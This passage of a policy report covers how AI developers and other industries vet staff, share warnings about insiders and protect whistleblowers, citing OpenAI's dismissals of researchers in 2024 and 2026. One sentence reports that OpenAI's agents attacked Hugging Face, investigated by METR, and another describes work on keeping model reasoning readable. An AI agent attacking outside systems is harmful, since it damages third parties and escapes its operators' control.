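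The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the head of its National Security Division, said his review had found no sign of racial bias in the department's decisions, and that genuine national security concerns had driven the cases. Some of the cases were serious. In November 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to obtain aircraft-engine technology from GE Aviation. But Olsen accepted that grouping cases under China's name had created a "harmful perception" that the department treated people with ties to China differently. He replaced the initiative with a strategy that also covered countries such as Russia and Iran. He also had his division supervise research cases more closely and consider whether civil or administrative penalties would be enough.

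The prosecutions affected many scientists who were never charged. In a survey of about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent, published in 2023 by Xie and colleagues, 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had thought of leaving the country. The survey reached people largely through a group that campaigned on the issue, so it probably overstates the fear. Even much lower figures would be a serious problem for AI developers, who depend heavily on researchers born in China. The developers' own screening can cause the same fear. PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*, which summarised a Financial Times report of June 2024, noted worries about xenophobia as companies such as Google and OpenAI tightened their checks.

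### What a suspected person can contest

Employees of defence contractors can contest the loss of a security clearance largely because of a case brought by William Greene, an aeronautical engineer. The Navy cut off his access to classified work in 1953, relying partly on informants he could not question, and he lost his job. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled that neither the president nor Congress had authorised such a procedure. President Eisenhower responded the next year with an executive order that gave contractor employees a right to a hearing.

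If the government proposed to revoke a clearance held by Dana, the engineer in the invented case, she would have 20 days to answer its Statement of Reasons. She could then bring a lawyer and witnesses before an administrative judge and question most of the people who had given evidence against her. If she lost, she could appeal to a board that looks for errors and does not accept new evidence.

Courts seldom go further, because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan worked at a Navy base that serviced nuclear submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance over old criminal convictions and a past drinking problem, then dismissed him because every job at the base required a clearance. Egan appealed to the board that reviews dismissals of federal employees. The Supreme Court ruled five to three that the board could check whether the job needed a clearance and whether the Navy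 had followed its procedures, but not whether the refusal was justified. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance", and that officials with the necessary expertise must make such predictions about a person. The dissenting justices thought Congress had meant the board to review the reasons as well.

An uncleared engineer at an AI developer has even fewer rights:

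| | Cleared employee of a contractor | Uncleared, at-will employee in California |
|---|---|---|
| Must someone explain the reason? | Yes, in a Statement of Reasons | No |
| Can the employee see the evidence? | Much of it, but not classified material or confidential sources | The personnel file, but not records of an investigation into a possible crime |
| Is there a hearing? | Yes, before an administrative judge | No |
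| Can anyone overturn the decision? | An appeal board; courts rarely | A court, if the reason was unlawful |

The cleared employee's hearing decides only whether she may see classified information. Her employer can dismiss her while she waits for it, and does not have to take her back if she wins.

An employee without a security clearance has a few other ways to learn about the finding. California's privacy law lets staff of large companies request the personal information held about them and ask for corrections. But the law exempts legally privileged documents, so a company that runs its inquiry through lawyers can withhold much of the material. If the employee sues for discrimination or retaliation, the company may have to hand over records. To sue, though, she first needs some basis for thinking the company acted for an unlawful reason, which is difficult if nobody has told her the reason.

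Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive counterintelligence evidence to itself and send developers only a recommendation about a person's access. This would protect informants, but it would also hide any mistake in the evidence from both the employee and the employer.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

A security critic can look much like an insider threat. Both may read about projects outside their own work and discuss the company with outsiders, and a manager who dislikes the criticism may welcome suspicion of the critic.

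Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* cites an April 2024 report by The Information that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The firings followed an internal investigation. Aschenbrenner had warned board members that China could infiltrate the company.

Aschenbrenner gave his own account that June. The main official reason for his dismissal, according to the commentary *openai 8 the right to warn*, was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He said that he had removed anything sensitive and that asking outsiders for comments this way was normal at the time. He also said OpenAI had told him that the security memo was the reason he was being dismissed rather than warned. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

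He does not dispute that he shared the document, so the disagreement is partly about the penalty. The best test would be to compare his treatment with how OpenAI treated other researchers who had shared similar documents but had not written to the board, but nobody has published that comparison.

### The three dismissals of autumn 2026

On 1 September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff called in three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. Some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk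 to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. A week later OpenAI called the three researchers to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

OpenAI said on 1 October that the three employees it had fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*). It later told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In a statement on 9 October, it said it had found a serious breach of trust beyond anything the researchers had described (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing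 three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it generally keeps employment matters private.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, answer the allegations one by one:

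- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR had hired Greenblatt to help. Korbak says he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing during the investigation. OpenAI dismissed him orally over how he had communicated with METR, he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), and gave him no details.
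- Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable by humans. He says that he had permission to speak to Greenblatt, kept his managers informed and removed company secrets from what he shared.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do, and that she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

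Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has a stronger case than if it had only objected to outspoken staff. It had an apparent leak, and employees had discussed work on an unapproved app that erased the record, so investigators could not check what they had said. OpenAI may also have evidence it cannot publish without revealing the secrets it is trying to protect.

Wang says OpenAI told her she was losing her job for repeatedly opening the executive's email, but a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI has not said publicly what the problem was. The disappearing messages are weak evidence of leaking. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. If, hypothetically, 80 per cent of leakers and 50 per cent of other staff used them, finding them on a phone would multiply the odds that its owner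 was a leaker by only 1.6. OpenAI says the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers also say they heard through rumours about an allegation involving a shared board-level memo, and that nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them. A company is more likely to catch its mistakes if it asks suspects for an explanation, though it does not have to accept the one they give.

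The precedent of 2024 may have encouraged OpenAI to say less. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary sympathetic to the researchers, thezvi observes that Aschenbrenner's account of the reason he was given made the company look worse, and accepts that OpenAI might have good reasons that it cannot easily disclose.

Other employees will draw conclusions from the dismissals, whatever the true reason for them. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. Wang's account could be especially harmful to security if staff believe it, because people who expect to be fired for admitting a mistake will hide it. OpenAI says it will continue to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

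Clearer rules would help to distinguish authorised contact from leaks. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic has published some such rules for its own staff. When it gave METR's employees access to its systems in October, it said its staff should share information with them except in certain categories, such as the internal designs of models. An Anthropic engineer can therefore tell that discussing a model's design with METR breaks a rule and that discussing a safety test probably does not.

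Some politicians had already taken the researchers' side. On the day the news broke, Representative Greg Casar said, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers" (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

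### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, which requires reports of critical safety incidents, has also protected some whistleblowers since January 2026. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents, so a safety researcher would usually qualify but an ordinary software engineer might not. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

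The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A developer that genuinely suspects a critic of theft would therefore be wise to record its evidence as it finds it and to show that it has treated other staff the same way.

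SB 53 does not list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR as recipients of protected reports, so it probably would not have protected Korbak's messages to METR. It might protect the concerns he and Balesni raised with managers about models whose reasoning humans cannot read, if a court accepted that the danger was specific enough. An older California law covers employees in any job who report suspected violations of the law to a government agency or a manager, but much of what worries safety researchers is legal.

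Federal protection is patchier. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. It does not protect them if they give the same document to a newspaper. Other federal laws protect people who report securities violations or serious dangers connected with a government contract.

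The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI-related dangers or breaches of federal law to their employer, a regulator or Congress. It would also expressly cover security lapses that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal advanced AI technology. A warning like Aschenbrenner's would qualify much more easily under this bill than under SB 53, because he would not have to show that the theft could lead to a catastrophe.

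## How do other industries share derogatory information about staff?

Dana's old employer had no duty to tell a rival developer why it dismissed her. Nuclear power plants, stockbrokers and banks have rules that deal with this problem directly. The FBI checks people who work with the most dangerous pathogens, and until 2023 the government also checked chemical plant workers against the terrorist watchlist. None of these American schemes requires the person to hold a security clearance.

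### A worker refused access at a nuclear plant

Nuclear plants take on many temporary workers when they shut a reactor for maintenance, and some of those workers move from plant to plant. Suppose Martin, a contract electrician, applies for such a job in Ohio. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* requires him to have "unescorted access" before he can enter the plant's protected area on his own. The same rules cover anyone who could affect the plant's safety or security through a computer, even from another site.

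The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plants and sets the requirements, but an employee of the plant's operator, called the reviewing official, decides whether to trust Martin. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Access Authorization*, workers do not have to be US citizens. The operator must confirm a foreign worker's immigration status, and since 2007 the NRC has given operators free use of a federal database for this.

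Martin first signs a consent form that lets the operator investigate him and share the results with other operators. If he will not sign, the operator can refuse him for that reason alone. He then lists his jobs over the past three years and explains why he left each one, and the operator questions his employers. If an employer does not answer within three business days, the operator records this and confirms the job through another source. The operator also takes his fingerprints for an FBI criminal-record check, reads his credit history, speaks to referees outside his family and has a psychologist or psychiatrist assess him.

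Suppose a former employer says it dismissed Martin for stealing tools, and Martin had left the dismissal out of his history. Falsifying the history is sufficient grounds for refusal, and the reviewing official refuses him.

The Ohio operator enters the refusal in the Personnel Access Data System, a database that operators share. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Power Plant Access Authorization Program* (2014), a guide from the industry's trade association, requires the entry to give the date of the refusal and the company that holds further information. The entry usually doesn't give the reason. Serious drug and alcohol violations are an exception, because the entry shows the person's five-year or permanent ban.

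Two months later Martin applies to a plant in Georgia. He has to declare the earlier refusal, and the Georgia operator will see it in the database even if he leaves it out. The operator cannot let him into the protected area, even with an escort, until it has completed the full initial screening. Because Martin has signed a release, the Ohio operator must give the Georgia operator the information it requests about the refusal, so the Georgia operator learns about the tools. It then makes its own decision, and might accept Martin if he could show that his former employer had confused him with someone else.

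Every operator can see that a refusal happened, but only an operator considering Martin gets the details. A defence contractor that looks up an applicant in the government's clearance database also sees a status, but has no similar right to ask for the reasons behind it.

### Suspensions, reports from colleagues and appeals

Operators share information more quickly when it concerns someone who already has access. If an operator learns something that casts doubt on a worker's trustworthiness, it must tell every other operator where the worker has active access, and it must do so the same day. Those operators then have to assess the information for themselves.

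Much of this information should come from colleagues. Everyone with unescorted access must pass an examination on recognising worrying behaviour, take refresher training about once a year and report any concerns to the reviewing official, directly or through a manager. An official who has reason to doubt the person must remove their access while investigating. These rules give staff a clear duty to report and someone to tell, but automatic removal could discourage reports from those who fear ending a colleague's career.

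The rules reduce that fear by treating a suspension differently from a refusal. Suppose the operator suspends Martin's access while it completes a check. Other operators can see the suspension, but his employer must not describe it to them as a refusal. If the check clears him, the operator must immediately remove anything from his records that links him to the suspension. Under this rule, Dana's two-week suspension would not appear in her records if the inquiry cleared her.

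The NRC also bars operators from basing a decision on an arrest that ended in an acquittal or a dismissed case. They cannot refuse someone solely because of an arrest more than a year old if nobody knows how the case ended.

If Martin contests the Ohio refusal, the operator must tell him the grounds and let him add information. Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's guide, the manager who reviews the decision must be at least as senior as the person who made it and come from outside the screening staff. Martin can ask in writing for the information behind the refusal, but the operator may remove the names of its sources. He has no plant access during the review. If he wins, the operator corrects or deletes any information the review found inaccurate.

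The NRC does not routinely review refusals, but Martin can complain to it if the operator did not give him a proper review. Under the industry guide, the operator's decision is final. However, a federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that the NRC's rules did not prevent a union from taking a refusal to an outside arbitrator, so a worker whose union contract allows arbitration may be able to challenge the decision that way.

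### How well the nuclear scheme works

No one appears to have published a count of the people refused access because of the nuclear database, or of the refusals that turned out to be wrong. A notice in the online library of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2020) records one failure. A plant inspected in 1999 had mistakenly given someone unescorted access, even though the background check had shown that the person failed a drug test with another employer.

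The scheme can also miss someone if no employer knows anything derogatory about them. According to press reports, Sharif Mobley, an American labourer, passed the checks and worked at several plants between 2002 and 2008. Yemen arrested him in 2010 as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. Nobody has shown that he did anything wrong at a plant, and he may have changed his views after his screening. The operators would have needed help from an intelligence agency to learn of any link to al-Qaeda. Operators tell the FBI's Threat Screening Center, which manages the terrorist watchlist, who has access to their plants. However, the access rules do not require the FBI to tell an operator what it knows about a worker.

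Nuclear plant operators depend on a database that their trade association controls. Areva, which then ran the database, reported in a news brief, *Nuclear Measurement plays an important role in Nuclear Power Plant staffing* (2010), that all 104 American plants used it. In February 2018 the utility Florida Power & Light sued the association for cutting off its access. Courthouse News reported that the utility was about to shut a reactor for maintenance and said it could not screen the extra workers efficiently. Its parent company, NextEra, had left the association and called the cut-off retaliation. That September a federal judge ruled that the association had acted within its contractual rights, according to Law360's *Florida Power & Light Company et al v. Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc* (2018). The utility still had a legal duty to share information but had lost the easiest way to do it.

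The rules grew stricter after the attacks of September 2001, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission twice told operators within a month to pay closer attention to who had access. They may now become looser, because in June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed to end repeat credit checks on existing workers, which it said had added little. Under the proposal, operators would audit their own programmes every three years instead of every two, and those that signed up for FBI alerts about new criminal activity could repeat their own record checks less often.

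The proposal would also cut how long operators keep records of refusals from five years to three. The industry guide told operators to make refusals since January 1997 identifiable, so an entry can already remain after the file explaining it has been discarded. If Martin applied again four years after his refusal, the new operator might see that Ohio had refused him but be unable to find out why.

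An executive order of May 2025 gave the NRC 18 months to finalise its revised rules, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*. The deadline passed in late November 2026, and no final version of the access proposal appears to have been published, so the existing rules still apply. The NRC has also decided to retire its separate inspection procedure for access authorisation and cover the parts that matter most for risk in broader procedures, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Inspectors may therefore spend less time checking whether operators screen people properly, which would make the scheme's results even harder to judge.

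### Pathogen laboratories: approved or denied

The government plays a much larger part in screening people who work with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that it considers most dangerous, such as anthrax. Under the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, a private or university laboratory cannot give anyone access to them without federal approval. The laboratory submits the person's name, and the person sends fingerprints and a questionnaire to the FBI. The FBI searches criminal, immigration and national security databases. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture then approves or denies access.

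The government automatically bars some people, including fugitives, anyone convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, and most nationals of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. It can also bar anyone whom a law-enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of being an agent of a foreign power. If an intercepted call suggested that a biologist worked for a foreign service, the government could deny the biologist access to anthrax without showing the laboratory the intercept.

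The government tells the laboratory whether it approved or denied the biologist, and the law does not require it to give the laboratory a reason for a denial. The government also notifies the biologist of a denial, and the biologist can appeal in writing, then go to federal court. But officials can consider secret evidence without showing it to the biologist if disclosure could harm national security or an investigation.

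A laboratory that ends a person's access must immediately notify the CDC or the Department of Agriculture and explain why. Approval lasts at most three years, after which the FBI has to check the person again.

A records search can find only information that someone has recorded. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher, posted the letters that killed five people in 2001, but he died in 2008 before prosecutors charged him. An expert panel reported in 2011 that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from holding a security clearance, and that the information had been available to anyone who looked for it. Since 2012, laboratories with the most dangerous agents have had to assess people's suitability themselves, before and during their access, alongside the FBI check.

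Britain's national security vetting is a clearance system, but it is a useful comparison because it covers some staff of private companies, including people at airports and nuclear sites. A government unit, United Kingdom Security Vetting, runs the checks and treats personal details as confidential. An employer generally learns whether the person has clearance and on what conditions. Existing staff and contractors who lose an internal appeal can appeal to the Security Vetting Appeals Panel, an independent body that advises on whether the decision should stand, but people refused clearance while applying for a job cannot.

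### Chemical plants and the lapse of 2023

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards covered about 3,200 American sites that held dangerous chemicals. CISA ran the programme, which Congress gave longer-term authorisation in 2014. Each site had to check the identity, criminal history and right to work of people with access to its sensitive areas. It also had to ensure they were checked for terrorist ties, which only the government could do. A company could submit names for comparison with the terrorist watchlist, or rely on a credential from another programme that made the same comparison.

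The plant usually learned nothing from this check. If a name matched, CISA passed the match to law-enforcement agencies, which could investigate without alerting the person. Officials could contact the plant if necessary to prevent a serious threat. Workers could ask the government to correct mistakes, but someone who did not know about a match had little reason to ask. This secrecy protected investigations, but it meant a suspect might continue to work near the chemicals.

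Congress let the programme's authority expire on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. CISA could no longer require plants to have security plans, inspect them or check names. It said plants had been submitting about 9,000 names a month and that the checks had found more than ten people with possible ties to terrorism over the life of the programme. CISA did not publish enough about those people for outsiders to judge how dangerous they were.

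Congress does not appear to have restored the programme. If plants had kept submitting names at the same rate, the government would have checked about 360,000 between the lapse and late November 2026:

- 9,000 names a month × 40 months = 360,000 names

Plants can still check criminal records and past jobs through ordinary employment screening. CISA still offers voluntary advice and site visits, but these do not include watchlist checks.

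### Brokers' termination notices

The scheme for stockbrokers most directly fixes the problem of uninformative references. A broker must register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that the SEC oversees. When a registered broker leaves a firm for any reason, the firm has 30 days to file a termination notice called Form U5 and give the broker a copy. If it dismissed the broker or allowed them to resign, it must explain why. It must also disclose whether it was investigating the broker for fraud, theft or breaches of investment rules.

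A new firm that wants to register the broker must obtain and review the latest notice. The public can see part of the record on FINRA's BrokerCheck website. If Dana had been a broker, the rival would have learned why her old firm dismissed her, and Dana would have had the same text when she answered the rival's questions.

The old firm may still have to defend what it wrote. New York gives it the strongest protection. In a 2007 case there, MetLife had written in a notice that a former employee, Chaskie Rosenberg, appeared to have broken company policies and might have been an accessory to money laundering. The state's highest court held that a firm cannot be liable for defamation over what it writes in these notices, partly because they are compulsory and help regulators protect the public. Many other states protect the firm only if it acted without malice. A broker can ask a FINRA arbitration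 panel to award damages or to recommend that FINRA remove a false statement.

This protection can also shield a vindictive employer. In 2016 three senators asked Wells Fargo whether it had put damaging statements on the forms of employees who had reported its fake accounts. Employees who have spoken out may find it hard to persuade another firm that the official reason for their dismissal is false, particularly in a state where they can't sue over it.

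Research on brokers' records shows results more clearly than anything available for the nuclear scheme. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) examined American financial advisers' public records from 2005 to 2015. About 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those found to have committed misconduct left their firms, and 44 per cent of those who left had another job in the industry within a year, even though their new firms could see the records. These records include customer disputes and regulators' penalties as well as termination notices, so they do not measure Form U5 alone. But they show that employers given derogatory information may decide that a profitable recruit is worth the risk.

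The scheme covers only registered people. If a brokerage firm dismisses a software engineer for copying its trading code, it does not normally file a Form U5 unless the engineer was also registered.

### References and warnings between banks

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets banks and other financial companies exchange information about people and organisations they suspect of money laundering or terrorism. Sharing is voluntary, but each company must register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, check that the other has registered and keep the information secure. A company that follows these rules cannot be sued for sharing the information or for failing to tell the person concerned.

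A bank could use this section to ask another bank about an account that a suspected employee had used to launder money, but it could not use the answer to decide whether to hire someone. The Treasury's rules allow it to use the information to detect and report these crimes, make decisions about accounts and transactions, and meet its duties under the same body of law. This limit on use is an important protection because the person has no right to see what the banks exchanged and no appeal.

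Section 355 of the same act is much more relevant to hiring. If one federally insured bank asks another for a reference, the second may disclose in writing that the person was possibly involved in "potentially unlawful activity". The law protects the bank that gives the reference even if its suspicion is mistaken, unless it acted with malicious intent. The former employer does not have to answer, and the act does not require either bank to show the applicant the reference. There appear to be no public figures on how often banks make these disclosures, and they may well still share other American employers' reluctance to give frank references.

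### What AI developers lack

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reviewed seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that they depended on clear requirements, compliance checks, means of enforcement, and an institution with authority and resources. The chemical programme lost all of these when its statute expired.

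AI developers have no federal regulator that can require them to share findings about staff. A nuclear operator answers another operator's questions because the NRC could penalise it for refusing, and ultimately revoke its licence. A brokerage firm files a frank notice because it must remain a FINRA member. An AI developer needs no comparable licence to train a model, and its engineers do not have to register with anyone.

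Government checks also need legal authority. Congress requires nuclear plants to collect fingerprints for FBI record checks, and a statute lets the FBI judge whether a biologist may be a foreign agent. An ordinary employer cannot order either check. A developer also cannot rely on the special protections from lawsuits that cover brokers' notices and banks' references.

A developer could adopt some of the fairness rules without a statute. It could tell Dana the grounds for a decision, let a manager from outside the security team review it, and erase the record of a suspension once an inquiry cleared her. It could also ask for her consent to share a finding. But nuclear workers consent because no plant in the country will give them access otherwise, whereas Dana could apply to a developer that did not ask.

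| Scheme | Who decides | What the employer learns | How the person can challenge it | In force in November 2026? | What it needs that AI developers lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | The plant's operator | That another operator refused access, and why if it asks | Internal review; arbitration for some union members | Yes, with looser rules proposed | A regulator, plant licences and access to FBI records |
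| Pathogen laboratories | CDC or the Department of Agriculture, after an FBI check | Approval or denial | Written appeal, then federal court | Apparently yes | A statute that controls access and authorises the check |
| Chemical plants | The plant, while the government handled watchlist matches | Usually nothing about a match | A request to correct errors | No, it lapsed in July 2023 | A statute and access to the watchlist |
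| Form U5 | The hiring firm | The old firm's stated reason | Arbitration; a lawsuit in some states | Apparently yes | Compulsory registration and legal protection for the notice |
| Bank references (section 355) | The hiring bank | A suspicion, if the old bank chooses to share it | A lawsuit if the old bank was malicious | Apparently yes | Statutory protection for the reference |
| Section 314(b) | Each bank, about accounts and transactions | Suspicions of money laundering or terrorism, which it cannot use for hiring | No appeal | Apparently yes | Statutory protection for sharing |

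## Which arrangements could work for AI developers?

AI developers aren't covered by special laws like those behind the schemes at nuclear plants and pathogen laboratories, but the government has offered to help them check their staff. The offer is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. The memorandum is mostly about how the military and intelligence agencies should adopt AI, but section 4(c) orders the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI. It gave them 120 days, until 3 October.

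### What the memorandum offers

A partnership may include sharing intelligence about threats, staging mock attacks on AI systems, protecting data centres and "assisting with personnel vetting". Agencies can choose which of these to provide, and companies can refuse them all. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* also describes the scheme as voluntary. The memorandum does not specify whom the agencies would vet, what they would tell the employer or how an engineer could correct a mistake. It creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so an engineer who lost access because of a faulty check could not rely on the memorandum in court.

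It is unclear what the agencies had set up by the deadline. An agency could agree to vet a developer's staff without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement would be little evidence that no agreement exists. The memorandum gave the NSA's share of the work to its AI Security Center. In October, NSA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI incidents from its "Super Intelligence Security Center", apparently the same body under a new name. According to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the agency also has a leading role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models, though its deputy director did not say which companies take part.

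Developers and agencies exchange technical information. In December, CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that the NSA had told agencies to upgrade their encryption after AI companies discovered weaknesses in it. But reporting a mathematical weakness doesn't lead to dismissals or lawsuits, whereas reporting an employee as a security risk can.

### What other federal measures say about staff

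Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with companies that wished to join. The clearinghouse's purpose is to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. A developer could use it to report a flaw in the software that protects its model weights, but it has no evident role in handling reports that an employee is a security risk.

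Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. According to press reports, it covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. An auditor might well ask how a company vets its staff, but the accord does not appear to require anyone to share a finding that an employee is a security risk.

Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI", has also established a Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the OpenAI recorder case showed why the force was important, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *סערה ב-OpenAI*. The White House statement quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) mentions American leadership and a report on AI's risks, so the force's role in personnel security is unclear.

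In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering insider threats among other risks. The framework could affect developers that sell to the military, but it would not itself create a channel for warnings about individuals. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes four newer House bills, which deal with investigating major cyber incidents, controlling AI agents on federal systems, CISA's role in protecting the technology sector and recruiting AI experts to CISA. The proposed investigations board might explain why nobody passed on a warning before a theft, but it would have no power to require anyone to share warnings.

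### An agency vets staff and recommends access

Just Security bases its idea of an access recommendation on the memorandum's offer of help with vetting. An agency would advise a developer to grant, limit or refuse a person's access. The developer might get written consent from the few dozen people who can copy its weights, then submit their names. The agency would search its records and reply to the company without describing an informant or an intercepted call.

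This design could cover foreign nationals such as Ding, Alfozan and Li, who could not have held ordinary clearances. But a single check at hiring would not be enough. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for its jobs, and that foreign states or competitors could put pressure on staff after they joined. An agency might detect a false identity before the person started work, but it would have to keep checking to discover later pressure.

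The memorandum lets agencies offer this help, and the engineer's consent would remove much of the difficulty with the Privacy Act, but other legal obstacles would remain. The FBI will run an employment fingerprint check for an ordinary private employer only if a statute authorizes it, and a presidential memorandum cannot provide that authority. Rules on searching intercepted communications for an American's name would also still apply.

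Capacity is probably a smaller problem. If six developers each submitted 50 people, the agency would have 300 to check, which is very few for the clearance system. DCSA, part of the Department of War, claims that AI is cutting background checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). One of its officials described having AI make "little tiny decisions" and then bring them to a human. That could help with a long queue, but the official reviewing the decisions would need enough time to notice when several of them rested on the same mistake.

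A developer would not have to follow the agency's recommendation, but few would ignore it, because a company that let an engineer keep access to model weights against official advice would have no excuse if it then lost the weights. The recommendation would therefore have much the same effect as a decision, but the engineer would not get the hearing that a cleared contractor's employee gets. The developer could not check the evidence, just as Anming Hu's university could not check what the FBI told it about him.

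Following the advice could also expose the developer to a discrimination suit, because the Civil Rights Act's national security exemption might not cover a job whose vetting was voluntary. If a Chinese-born American lost access and sued, the developer might have to defend a decision whose reasons it had never seen. Congress could solve this by requiring the vetting for a short list of jobs and giving the people in them a right of appeal, as it did for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

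### Cleared security officers receive warnings

Developers could also copy the arrangement used for defence contractors. Each developer would have a few security officers with clearances, and agencies would give them classified warnings. A RAND study by Mitch and colleagues on how government could strengthen security at AI developers includes intelligence sharing among its voluntary options, but this specific arrangement comes from the contractor system.

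The legal basis for sharing classified intelligence with developers' staff already exists. A developer with a facility clearance has cleared staff, and the Department of Homeland Security can sponsor clearances for people at companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers have also been recruiting people who understand intelligence and security work. Constantin reports that OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, that a former head of the NSA sits on its board, and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles. Former officials must still have a current clearance and a need to know before they can read new intelligence.

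A cleared security officer could learn much more than a recommendation would reveal, including how the agency got the information and how far it trusts the source. The officer could also correct the agency's mistakes. For example, if an informant described "the tall engineer on the storage team who went to Lisbon", the agency might settle on the wrong person, but the security officer would know that two engineers fit that description.

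The officer then has to act on the warning but cannot explain it to a manager who has no clearance. A developer could prepare for this by letting its security chief move anyone away from the weights for, say, 30 days without giving a reason. That would give one person considerable power, and the engineer would have no hearing because nobody could describe the accusation. The company would need somebody else with a clearance, perhaps a board member, to review each use of this power.

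This design works only when an agency chooses to share, and the agencies would have the same reasons not to as they do now. Knowing the officer personally would make them less nervous about talking, but would not oblige them to. And a start-up with 50 employees might have no one suitable to clear.

### An information-sharing centre for AI

Banking, electricity and other industries have information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), through which members warn each other of attacks. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) proposes one for AI, set up through the Department of Homeland Security, in which developers and national security agencies would exchange intelligence about threats. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended something similar.

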